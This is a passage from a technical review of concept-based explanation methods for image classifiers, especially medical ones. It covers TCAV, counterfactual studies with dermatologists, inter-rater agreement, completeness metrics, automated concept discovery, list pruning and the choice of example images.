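R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression explains. Suppose R² is 0.6 and three images have sensitivities of 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so Br is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the sensitivities were −2, 2 and 6, the mean would still be 2, but the standard deviation would be 4 and Br only 0.3. A concept scores high when the network encodes it well and responds to it consistently. The analyst then divides all the scores by the largest absolute value, so they lie between −1 and 1.

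The team tested six measurements of the nuclei: their area, two measures of shape and three of texture. Two texture measures stood out. Contrast, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ strongly in brightness, favoured a tumour prediction, with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Correlation, which is high when the brightness of neighbouring pixels is easy to predict, counted against it, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. The −1 means only that this effect was the strongest of the six. Graziani and colleagues point out that the grading system also treats unusually dark nuclei as a warning sign.

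For the Euler coefficient, one of the shape measures, R² was so unstable that the vector may have been little more than a random direction, and Br was close to zero. One weakness of the R² check is that the paper does not mention testing the fit on separate patches, and a regression with far more activations than images can fit its own data well by chance.

Graziani and colleagues' measurements are precise, but they are averages, while the clinical concept, nuclear pleomorphism, is how much the nuclei vary in size and shape. A patch of uniform, medium-sized nuclei can have the same average nuclear area as a patch that mixes tiny nuclei with huge ones, but only the second is pleomorphic. The standard deviation of nuclear area within each patch would have been closer to the clinical term, and the same method could have used it.

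Clinicians do not always prefer to grade concepts by degree. For the SkinCon vocabulary, dermatologists marked each of the 48 terms as present or absent, whereas Graziani and colleagues, who work on medical image analysis, looked for concepts they could measure.

### Naming what a model has learned

The lists discussed so far existed before anyone looked at the model's behaviour. People can also start from that behaviour and name the changes that alter a prediction. They usually do this with *counterfactual* images, which are edited so that the model gives a different answer.

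In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) studied five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that are designed to tell melanomas from harmless lookalikes. For each classifier, they trained a generative model to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. The training discourages changes that do not affect the prediction, so any difference between the two versions should be one that affects the classifier's output.

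Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, compared the versions of 192 photographs for each of the five classifiers, without knowing which version was which, and recorded the differences they saw. At about half an hour per 20 pairs, this comes to about 24 hours of work per person, compared with 20 minutes for XpertXAI's list.

Many of the differences the dermatologists named between two pictures were familiar signs of disease. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common, and they also noted the number of colours and the blue-whitish veil. But they named many features outside the lesion too, such as hair, skin grooves, brown spots and a pinker background. The SkinCon list, also written by dermatologists, includes only skin findings. This suggests that the task, whether describing skin disease or comparing two pictures, affects which features people name at least as much as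 their profession does.

The "pinker" background is another case where a clinician and an engineer might name the same change differently. The dermatologists described the skin, while DeGrave and colleagues noticed that the tint often covered the whole image and suspected the lighting or the camera's colour balance. They tested this by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. Making images pinker shifted one classifier's output towards benign and another's towards malignant, as expected from the dermatologists' notes. The engineering name was more useful here because it suggested an experiment and a possible remedy, such as correcting the colours.

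They could not settle on a name for the second most common difference in ordinary photographs, darker background skin, which always went with a malignant prediction. It could reflect the patient's skin tone or the lighting, and the edited images don't show which. Calling it "skin tone" would suggest that the classifier is biased against patients with dark skin, while "underexposed" would suggest a fault in the photography. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying, partly because cameras often reproduce dark skin poorly.

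In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) made discussion between clinicians and researchers part of their method. They studied eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and outer eye. Their software changes one attribute of an image at a time and keeps the attributes that affect the prediction most. An ophthalmologist or chest radiologist then suggests what has changed in the image. A panel that includes clinicians, machine-learning engineers and social scientists discusses why the change might help the model.

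| Prediction | Change that makes it more likely | Panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | Wider veins in the retina | A known association with smoking |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Make-up reflects sex and age, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age |
| Poor control of blood sugar | A thinner arcus, a ring at the edge of the cornea that grows more common with age | The screening programme that supplied the images refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are fairly healthy |
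| Abnormal chest X-ray | A change in exposure | Hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and the exposure of these images varies more |

Explaining the arcus and the exposure requires knowing how patients and images entered the data set. An ophthalmologist can recognise an arcus and know that it comes with age, but not know which patients the screening programme sends away.

Researchers can describe even the direction of a change inconsistently. Lang and colleagues report in their results that the model was more likely to classify darker, over-exposed X-rays as abnormal, but their abstract refers to under-exposure. A list that contained only the word "exposure" would hide the contradiction.

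Lang and colleagues say that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed some of these associations. This is plausible but untested, because no separate group of clinicians or engineers reviewed the same images. The panel's explanations are also hypotheses. For the eyeliner, the team found that the same attribute made the model more likely to predict a female patient, which supports the panel's explanation but doesn't prove it.

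Lang and colleagues report cases in which the experts could see that an image had changed but could not describe or explain the change. DeGrave and colleagues warn that people may overlook patterns that only a machine would use. So although both methods can add concepts to a list, neither can show that the list is complete.

### Measuring agreement

If a dermatologist and an engineer name a concept differently, their professions may not be the reason, because two dermatologists might differ just as much. Researchers therefore need to know how much any two people agree.

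Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, asked five people to sort and name what a network had used to recognise 12 species of bird. The participants saw about 1,500 heatmaps and chose their own groups and names. For most species, they left 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed, often because the highlighted area fell on the background or seemed to be noise.

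The researchers then matched the groups of each pair of participants. When each group could match only one group made by the other person, 78% of the heatmaps that both people had named fell into matching groups. When one group could match several smaller ones, the figure rose to 91%.

The names agreed less than the groups did. Under one-to-one matching, only 57% of names had the same meaning, such as "beak" and "nose". But in almost 98% of cases, one name at least covered part of the other, as with "open wing" and "wing". For the Green Jay, 77% of the heatmaps were in matching groups, but only 37% had equivalent names.

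Much of the disagreement was therefore about how finely to divide the bird into parts. However, the 98% figure is generous, because pairs such as "wing" and "wing and eye" also count towards it. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues do not say how much the participants knew about birds, so it is unclear from the study whether experts would have agreed more.

Once people share a list of terms, researchers can measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance. Suppose two dermatologists look for irregular streaks in 100 images:

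| | Second dermatologist: present | Second dermatologist: absent |
|---|---|---|
| First dermatologist: present | 10 | 5 |
| First dermatologist: absent | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 images, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Each of them reports streaks in 15% of the images. If they did so at random, both would say "present" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of cases and "absent" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, for a chance agreement of 0.745. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieve:

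κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each dermatologist had reported streaks in half of the images, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8, because the agreement expected by chance would be only 50%.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference for long lists of rare terms, such as SkinCon's. If the 94% agreement between its dermatologists covers all 48 terms, with about three ticked per image, chance agreement would be about 88%. Kappa would then be roughly (0.94 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about 0.5. This estimate uses rounded figures, but it suggests that dermatologists with a fixed vocabulary and the same photographs still disagree a good deal. It also averages over all the terms, some of which are probably much harder to agree on than others.

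Kappa can also be negative. DeGrave and colleagues asked their dermatologists which image in each pair looked more like a melanoma and compared their answers with those of the classifiers. One classifier had never been trained on images taken through a dermatoscope, and its kappa on such images was below zero, meaning that it disagreed with the dermatologists more often than expected by chance. These values measure agreement between dermatologists and classifiers, not how often the two dermatologists chose the same words.

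### Reconciling the terms

Kappa only works if both people choose from the same terms, so a panel that begins with free descriptions has to merge them first. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, each dermatologist described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team then grouped the descriptions, so that "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" both became "prominence of skin grooves". For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could pick from the merged terms or type a new one.

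A mixed panel could use the same procedure with a few additions. Members should write down their terms separately before discussing them, because otherwise the others may adopt the most senior person's terms. When two terms differ only in how specific they are, the panel can keep both and record the narrower one under the broader one, such as "open wing" under "wing". When two terms imply different causes, such as "pink skin" and "pink lighting", the panel can use a neutral description like "pinker image" until someone tests which cause is right.

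After merging the terms, the members should independently label a fresh set of images and compute kappa for each term. Agreement on the images they have already discussed would partly reflect the discussion. If kappa is low, the panel can write a clearer definition, merge the term with a broader one or drop it. However, a model may rely on a sign that people find hard to label consistently, and dropping the term would leave that sign out of the explanations.

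### The missing comparison

A study testing whether clinicians and researchers name concepts differently would have to give both groups the same task. It would need clinicians with no background in machine learning, researchers with no medical training, and enough of each to measure variation within each group. None of the studies above meets these conditions. Storås and colleagues' gastroenterologists all knew machine learning, DeGrave and colleagues had two dermatologists and no comparison group, and Lang and colleagues' panel worked together.

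A suitable study could proceed in four steps:

1. Each participant learns what the model predicts and lists the concepts they would test, without seeing its behaviour.
2. Each participant sees the same pairs of edited images in random order and describes the differences. Some pairs contain a change that the organisers made on purpose, such as a disease sign, an artefact or a gradual increase in size.
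3. People who do not know the participants' professions sort the answers by fineness, by whether they describe a degree or mere presence, by disease stage, and by whether they refer to disease or to an artefact.
4. The organisers add or remove the named features in new images and check whether the model's predictions change as each participant's list implies.

The first two steps would separate the effect of profession from the effect of the task. If clinicians left artefacts off their initial lists but named them as readily as researchers did when shown the image pairs, a team could get a more balanced list just by showing clinicians the pairs.

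The main comparison would be between how often people in the same profession use matching terms and how often people in different professions do. If two clinicians use matching terms 60% of the time, and a clinician and a researcher do so 58% of the time, profession hardly matters and a team would gain more from adding people of any background. If the second figure were 30%, there would be a strong case for including both professions. The last step would show whose extra concepts the model uses.

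## Checking the list for missing and surplus concepts

A panel can agree on every term and still leave out the feature that most affects the model's output. It can also produce a list too long for anyone to use. Testing concepts one at a time doesn't reveal either problem, so researchers also test the list as a whole.

### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a model's accuracy survives when only the listed concepts are available. They first compute concept scores, which show how closely the activations for each part of an image match each concept vector. A small network then tries to rebuild the layer's activations from these scores, and the unchanged second part of the model turns the result into a prediction. The *completeness* of the list is

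completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance accuracy) / (model's accuracy − chance accuracy)

Suppose a model that separates melanomas from moles is right on 90% of images, guessing is right on 50%, and predictions from the concept scores alone are right on 80%. Completeness is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75, so the list recovers three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. Without the correction for chance, a list that did no better than guessing would score 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.56.

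High completeness does not prove that the names are right. The formula doesn't contain any names, so swapping the labels "streaks" and "globules" would leave completeness the same. The vectors also need not correspond to anything nameable. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that even a random direction in the activations carries some information about the class. With as many random vectors as the layer has activations, the scores would almost certainly preserve everything in the layer, and completeness would be 1, provided no threshold removes the small scores.

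Completeness can also be high when the list misses a rare shortcut. If the melanoma model relies on a ruler in 2% of images, and the list-based prediction is wrong on exactly those, its accuracy is 88% instead of 90%, and completeness is still 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95.

The formula compares the model's predictions and the list-based predictions with the true labels, not with each other. If each is wrong on 10 of 100 images, but on different ones, completeness is 1 although they disagree on 20 images. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) instead measure how closely the concepts can reproduce the model's outputs. They prove that the output error is at most the error in rebuilding the activations, multiplied by a constant for how strongly the rest of the network can amplify a change. They add that the meaning of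 the concepts must be evaluated separately.

A low completeness score does not show which concepts are missing. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of its ten concepts are present, where each concept appears independently in half of the inputs. With all ten concepts, completeness is 1. With any nine, it is 0, because the answer always depends on the tenth. The score is the same whichever concept is missing, and it wrongly suggests that the other nine are useless. Completeness can also be low because the concept vectors are poor or the small network failed to learn, even if the list is fine.

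The explanations may not reveal that a concept is missing from the list. In experiments with shortened lists, *CI-CBM* (2026) found that when a concept that defines a class was missing, the explanations shifted to closely related concepts still on the list. The resulting explanations look plausible, so a reader has little reason to suspect a gap.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept lists are normally incomplete, since labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A bottleneck model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" may be accurate only if information about scales leaks through the values of other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends some leakage as useful. But leakage makes completeness harder to interpret, because a score computed from leaky values also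 reflects information that the concept names don't cover.

One way to avoid this problem is to use human labels instead of a network's concept scores. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) does so before training the model. The study drew 210 lists of 50 attributes each from the 312 in a bird data set, and measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the labels alone. Because the lists were equally long, differences in accuracy between them reflect their content. An analyst could compare this accuracy with the accuracy from concept scores. If the scores give much higher accuracy, they probably carry information that the concept names don't describe.

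### Discovering concepts automatically

A widely used method for finding missing concepts with software is automated concept-based explanation (ACE), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. It works on one class at a time:

1. **Segment the images.** ACE cuts each image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 images per class and cut each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. This gives up to 7,250 segments.
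2. **Cluster the segments.** ACE enlarges each segment to the size of a normal image, runs it through the network and groups segments with similar activations. Ghorbani and colleagues made 25 clusters, kept the 40 segments closest to the centre of each, and dropped clusters whose segments came from only one or a few images.
3. **Score the clusters.** Each remaining cluster supplies the example images for a concept vector, and ACE computes its TCAV score.

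The most important cluster for the class "basketball" in a standard network showed players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. Someone writing a list by hand would surely have included the ball but might not have thought of the jersey.

ACE can still miss concepts. Yeh and colleagues tested it on synthetic images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which affected the correct answer. People who looked at ACE's clusters identified three of the five on average. They identified all five with Yeh and colleagues' own method, which searches for vectors that make the list as complete as possible.

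### Planted biases in skin histopathology

Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, tested whether ACE could expose biases in networks that classify microscope images of skin. They built five networks in four skin cancer settings, and planted a different bias in four of them:

| Bias | How the team planted it | What ACE returned |
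|---|---|---|
| Too few tumours | Halved the chance of drawing a tumour image during training | Four of five significant clusters favoured "non-cancerous"; with balanced data, all of them favoured "cancerous" |
| Different image sources | Took melanomas from one collection and other skin cancers from another, without matching the colours | One significant cluster, with every patch from the same collection |
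| Missing tissue | Left out slides showing a deep layer of the skin | Five of six significant clusters favoured "non-cancerous"; without the bias, one of five did |
| Marker | Drew a red square in the corner of every cancer image | A cluster of red squares |

A red square is easy to dismiss as a sign of cancer, but the other biases were harder to recognise. The team printed the class of each patch to confirm that the second cluster came from one collection, and the charts for "too few tumours" and "missing tissue" looked much the same. The study shows that ACE's output contains traces of these biases, but because the researchers knew which bias they had planted, it doesn't show that a pathologist would find an unknown one.

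The evidence that the first bias harmed the network is also weak. The published accuracy figures for that experiment are consistent with a test set of ten images, six with cancer and four without.

Sauter and colleagues left out one planned bias, in which the label depended on the tissue at the centre of the image. ACE shows cropped segments, so a user can't tell where in the image they came from. Sauter and colleagues recommend heatmaps for such cases.

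They also found that, because ACE places each segment on a grey background, their networks treated the segment's outline as a sign of cancer. The problem disappeared when they covered random parts of the training images with grey patches, but an auditor who receives a finished model can't change how its developers trained it.

Some of the explanations were less intuitive than those for everyday photographs, because interpreting a cluster of tissue patches requires knowledge of pathology. Sauter and colleagues found the bar charts of scores especially abstract from a clinical point of view, but this was their own impression, as they did not run a user study.

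### Does discovery remove human bias?

Ghorbani and colleagues developed ACE partly because people may fail to think of the right concepts to test. ACE helps because it can find a concept, such as a jersey or a red square, without anyone having to suspect it first.

Choosing the settings and naming the concepts still require human judgement. Sauter and colleagues chose the number of clusters by trial and error, because too many clusters produced duplicate concepts and too few mixed different concepts together. An analyst who adjusts the number until the clusters look sensible will tend to get clusters that match their expectations. Discarding clusters that come from only a few images can also remove a rare artefact before anyone sees it.

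People name the same cluster differently. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe clusters in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word for a cluster or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

People also tend to see what they already know, so discovery moves much of the bias from choosing concepts to naming them. This is still an improvement, because a second person can name the same segments independently and the team can compare the names, which it can't do for a concept that nobody thought of.

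### How many concepts people can use

Adding concepts can make a list more complete but also harder to use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied this tradeoff, as well as the choice of example images and how easily concepts can be learned. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three of the four groups saw photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were present. They then used explanations based on those concepts to guess which of four classes the model had predicted. The fourth group saw example images instead of concepts.

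| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people recognised a smaller share of the concepts. They spent more time per image but less per concept (about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts, versus 2.2 with eight), so some of the decline in recognition may come from people rushing through a tedious task.

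Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how many of the model's predictions each one explained correctly. Only 6% chose 64, and 82% chose 8, 16 or 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. Their data support short lists, but not a sharp limit at 32. Recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32, and guesses about the model's prediction hardly changed.

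It is unclear whether the same limit applies to specialists. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect the recognition results to hold regardless of how much people know about machine learning, since the task is only to find things in pictures. Medical expertise may make a difference, because a dermatologist who uses "plaque" and "scale" every day already knows what the terms mean and may manage a longer list. But the disagreements over SkinCon's 48 terms suggest that skin signs are harder to judge than sofas and lamps. The gastroenterologists in Storås and colleagues' study also mostly preferred simple explanations.

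The limit of 32 concepts has so far been found with lay people looking at everyday scenes. The preference for short lists may depend more on the reader's task than on their profession. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that a developer looking for faults might accept a more complicated explanation if it were more accurate. The experiment would be easy to repeat with clinicians, using terms from their own field.

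It also concerns how many concepts a person has to consider at once. A computer can test hundreds and show only those that matter for a given image.

### Pruning the list

Several recent methods shorten lists automatically. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with thousands of unnamed features extracted from a network's activations, then repeatedly adds the one that best accounts for the remaining differences between a small bottleneck model and the model it is copying. The bottleneck model reached 90% of its final accuracy with 27 or fewer concepts on three sets of everyday photographs, but needed 135 on images of seven kinds of skin lesion.

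The larger number far exceeds the 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. Stammer and colleagues attribute it to a difficult task with unbalanced classes and to the weakness of the model they were copying. Their method eases the conflict by using only as many concepts as an image needs. It reached 90% confidence with two concepts for a picture of a gorilla, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

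The method selects concepts by how well they match the original model, not by whether they are medically correct, so a shortcut in the model can end up on the list. Stammer and colleagues count this as a limitation, but an auditor would want to see the shortcut. They advise having a person check the concept names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

Other methods remove unreliable concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) measured how much each concept's score changed when they added noise, blur and other damage to images. They tested three bottleneck models with lists of 2,048 or 4,589 concepts for everyday photographs. Dropping the least stable 22% to 41% of concepts and retraining the final stage raised accuracy on damaged images by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. Random lists of the same length never beat the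 full list. The gain is small, and the shortened lists are still far too long to read.

In one of the models, the least stable concepts came from small, thin image fragments. In medicine, pruning unstable concepts could therefore remove tiny signs that doctors rely on, such as microaneurysms.

Duplicates seem the safest concepts to remove. Yeh and colleagues reduced 70 discovered concepts to 53 by dropping one from each pair whose vectors were less than about 18 degrees apart. But removing every concept that looks unnecessary at once can remove concepts the list needs. Suppose "enlarged heart outline" and "wide heart" each give a completeness of 0.6 alone, and still 0.6 together. Each looks unnecessary while the other is on the list, but removing both lowers completeness to 0. *ReCAP* (2026) deals with this by removing one concept at a time and checking again.

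*Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that pruning concepts that contribute little to any prediction can also leave a class without any concepts. *ReCBM* (2026) is stricter, accepting a shorter list only if the model remains as accurate as before on both the task and all the original concepts, including those left off.

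These methods treat a concept as surplus if predictions don't depend on it. That makes sense for a bottleneck model, which has to predict every concept on its list. In an audit, finding that "ruler" has no effect is a useful result, and the concept should stay on the list because the model may start to rely on it after retraining.

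## Choosing example images, in one domain and in the next

Once a team has agreed on a concept list, someone has to collect images for each concept. These images determine what the team tests, because the model never receives a concept's name. TCAV computes the vector for "dog" from pictures with and without dogs, and the word only labels the result. Two people who agree on the word can therefore test different things. If one collects portraits of dogs and the other collects street scenes that include a dog, the second vector may partly represent pavements and parked cars.

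### One classifier, two image collections

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much the choice of images matters. They used one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and two public image collections with labelled objects, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). For each of 32 fairly common concepts, they trained one concept vector on each collection.

The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%.

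They then compared the two vectors for each concept using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product, so (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96. The average similarity for the 32 concepts was only about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table). The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" but 0.006 for "bag" and −0.024 for "rock".

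A similarity of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. The layer has 512 activations, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09. Most of the pairs were therefore barely more similar than random directions.

Pascal and ADE20k differ in ways that their labels don't show. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A classifier trained to detect beds could therefore rely partly on fur if it was trained on Pascal, or partly on other bedroom furniture if it was trained on ADE20k.

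The images may not explain all of the disagreement. With 512 activations, many different directions can separate the same two sets almost equally well, so two vectors from separate halves of one collection would also differ. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report comparing vectors from such halves. They also compared the vectors, not the TCAV scores, which might differ less.

However, they found similar disagreement with two other explanation methods. One method names each neuron after the concept it responds to most. About half of the 123 neurons they examined received very different names from the two collections (the count is 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix). For example, neuron 239 was named "pool table" with one and "horse" with the other. The other method lists the concepts that best predict the model's answer. For a hockey arena, these were grandstand, goal, ice rink and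 scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the model's training data. To check the resemblance, they suggest retraining only the network's last layer on the probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained version matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. This check needs no concept labels, so a team can run it before paying anyone to annotate images.

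However, images that closely resemble the training data also share its correlations. If most of the rulers in the training photographs lie next to melanomas, a matching probe set for "ruler" will also mostly show melanomas. It is safer to match the camera, magnification and staining but choose the contents of the images deliberately.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "the model recognised a bathroom by the toilet and the bathtub" suggests that the model can recognise toilets and bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by measuring *learnability*, or how accurately a simple classifier can detect a concept from a network's activations. They measured accuracy with average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks images with the concept ahead of the others. To compare common and rare concepts fairly, they adjusted the scores as if every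 concept and scene appeared in one in 365 images.

The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. In a second test, on bird photographs, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, more than any of the five concepts that one method used to explain it: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). All ten scenes examined closely had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene.

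They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, arguing that a model can hardly base its answer on a concept it recognises less well than the class itself.

The low average precisions make the concepts look harder to detect than they are. Suppose that one of 365 images shows a bathtub, and the classifier ranks it above 95% of the others, which gives an AUC of 95%. About 18 images without a bathtub still rank higher, so the average precision is only 1/19, or about 5%. A median average precision of 7.6% is therefore compatible with fairly good detection.

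The comparison with the classes is also uneven, because the scene model learned its classes from scene labels throughout training, whereas the concept classifiers learned from fixed activations and sometimes had barely more than ten positive examples. The activations came from a network trained on ImageNet, although Ramaswamy and colleagues say that using activations from a scene network made no significant difference. Koh and colleagues had shown that a network recognises the bird attributes much better when it is trained to do so.

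A model can also use a concept that is hard to detect. In Huang and Chang's counting network, the count was difficult to read from the middle layers, yet changing the activations there changed the answer. A model that recognizes bathrooms might combine weak evidence of a bathtub, a toilet and tiles without detecting any of them reliably. In medicine, excluding concepts that are hard to detect would tend to remove small or rare signs, as would pruning unstable concepts.

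Poor learnability is still a good reason not to report a score, since a vector that cannot detect its concept may point in almost any direction. The useful comparison is with chance, such as a classifier trained on shuffled labels, not with the class. A concept that fails can stay on the list as "not tested" until someone finds better images. Otherwise, readers may assume the model does not use it.

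### Balancing concepts that occur together

A concept that a classifier detects easily can still have a misleading vector if it usually appears with another concept. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* gives an example from a collection of celebrity portraits, where beards and neckties often appear in the same pictures of men and produce similar vectors.

Suppose an analyst collects 100 portraits with neckties, 80 of which show beards, and 100 without neckties, 20 of which show beards. A classifier that detects only beards is right 80% of the time. If half of the portraits in each set show beards, the same classifier is right only 50% of the time, so training doesn't reward detecting beards. The aim is to make the other concept equally common in both sets, whether at 50% or 20%.

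In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) chose positive and negative example images for six findings in photographs of the retina. Each set had 45 images. They could balance the other findings between the positive and negative sets because experts had outlined every finding in the images. Without such labels, someone would have to check the images by hand for each finding to be balanced.

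When a finding is rare, there are few example images to choose from. Only one of the four image sources had labels for neovascularization (the growth of fragile new blood vessels), and only 49 of its 1,842 images showed it. A positive set of 45 images therefore uses nearly all of them and reflects any peculiarities of that source.

The sources of the images need balancing too. If the positive images come from one hospital and the negative images from another, the vector may represent the camera rather than the concept. One of the four sources had 81 images, all showing microaneurysms, so it could not supply negative examples for that concept. The effect was probably small, because that source supplied only about 4% of the available positive images.

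Cropping an example image to the area around the relevant finding removes the rest of the picture, but when Storås and Sundgaard tried this, the results did not differ significantly from those with whole images. Cropping also cannot separate signs that overlap, such as redness and scaling on the same patch of skin.

Sometimes the necessary images don't exist, because one sign almost never appears without the other. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes correcting the vectors after training, with a penalty that pushes them towards being perpendicular while keeping each one pointing towards its own concept. This can help with unrelated concepts, such as beards and neckties. It is riskier for medical signs that share a visual feature, such as two kinds of bleeding, because their vectors should be somewhat similar. The correction also separates only the concepts that are on the list.

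Some correlations involve the diagnosis itself, as with suspicious signs and melanoma, and the choice of negative images then matters even more.

### How many images, and who should inspect them

The number of positive images per concept varies widely between studies. Kim and colleagues collected 30 for "arms", while Ramaswamy and colleagues had hundreds for "dog". In *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024), Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues trained concept vectors with 30, 50, 200 and 1,000 positive images to test how the number affects accuracy. With 30 or 50, accuracy was fairly low for some concepts and varied from layer to layer. Larger sets gave better and steadier accuracy, and 1,000 images gave the highest.

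Few medical concepts have even 200 labelled examples, let alone 1,000, and most SkinCon terms had fewer than 50 in its main collection. But a narrow concept photographed in a standard way may need fewer images than the broad concepts Tětková and colleagues tested, such as "sport", which covers everything from gymnastics to cycling.

Plotting accuracy against the number of example images is therefore more useful than setting a fixed minimum. The analyst can train the vector with 20, 40 and 60 images, measure its accuracy each time on images kept aside, and stop when more images no longer help. If accuracy is still rising after all the available images have been used, the analyst should report that. The number of random images to use for contrast is a separate question.

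A specialist should check that every positive image shows the concept and that no negative image does. A researcher who knows where the images came from should look for anything else the positive images share, such as a hospital, camera or coloured background. It also helps to show a colleague the positive set without naming the concept and ask what the images have in common. If the concept is "plaque" and the colleague says "children's skin", the set needs revising.

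### Retrieving and generating examples

Collecting images by hand limits how many concepts a team can test, so researchers have looked for ways to automate it. Tětková and colleagues use *knowledge graphs*, databases that link concepts by relations such as "is a kind of". Unlike a search engine, their system makes a user who types "house" choose whether they mean a building, a television drama, a style of music or the United States House of Representatives. It then shows example images, and the user can move up to "building" or down to "cottage" until the examples match what they had in mind.

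The images come from Wikimedia Commons, a free media archive where volunteers have linked files to entries in one of these graphs. The archive had 31,158 pictures of cats, compared with 1,080 in Pascal, but only 128 of tow trucks. For four of the five concepts the researchers compared, classifiers trained and tested on Wikimedia images were more accurate than those trained and tested on Pascal images. The researchers suggest using specialised graphs for medicine but did not try any.

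In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested three image generators: Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1. They chose 41 everyday concepts, collected 3,860 real images, and had each generator make 200 images per concept from a fixed prompt. They then computed concept vectors in four image classifiers.

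The average cosine similarity between vectors from real and generated images was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. Similarity was highest for patterns with a simple structure, such as "waffled" (0.81 to 0.87), and much lower for "fin" (0.15 to 0.32).

The generated images were also too much alike. When the researchers split a concept's images into two groups and computed a vector from each, the two vectors agreed more closely for generated images than for real ones, regardless of group size. Someone who checks only whether a vector is stable would therefore prefer the generated images, even though their vectors are stable partly because the images leave out much of the real variety.

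The supplement to *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* lists TCAV scores for every concept, and some change a great deal:

| Concept and class | Real images | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honeycombed" for honeycomb | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
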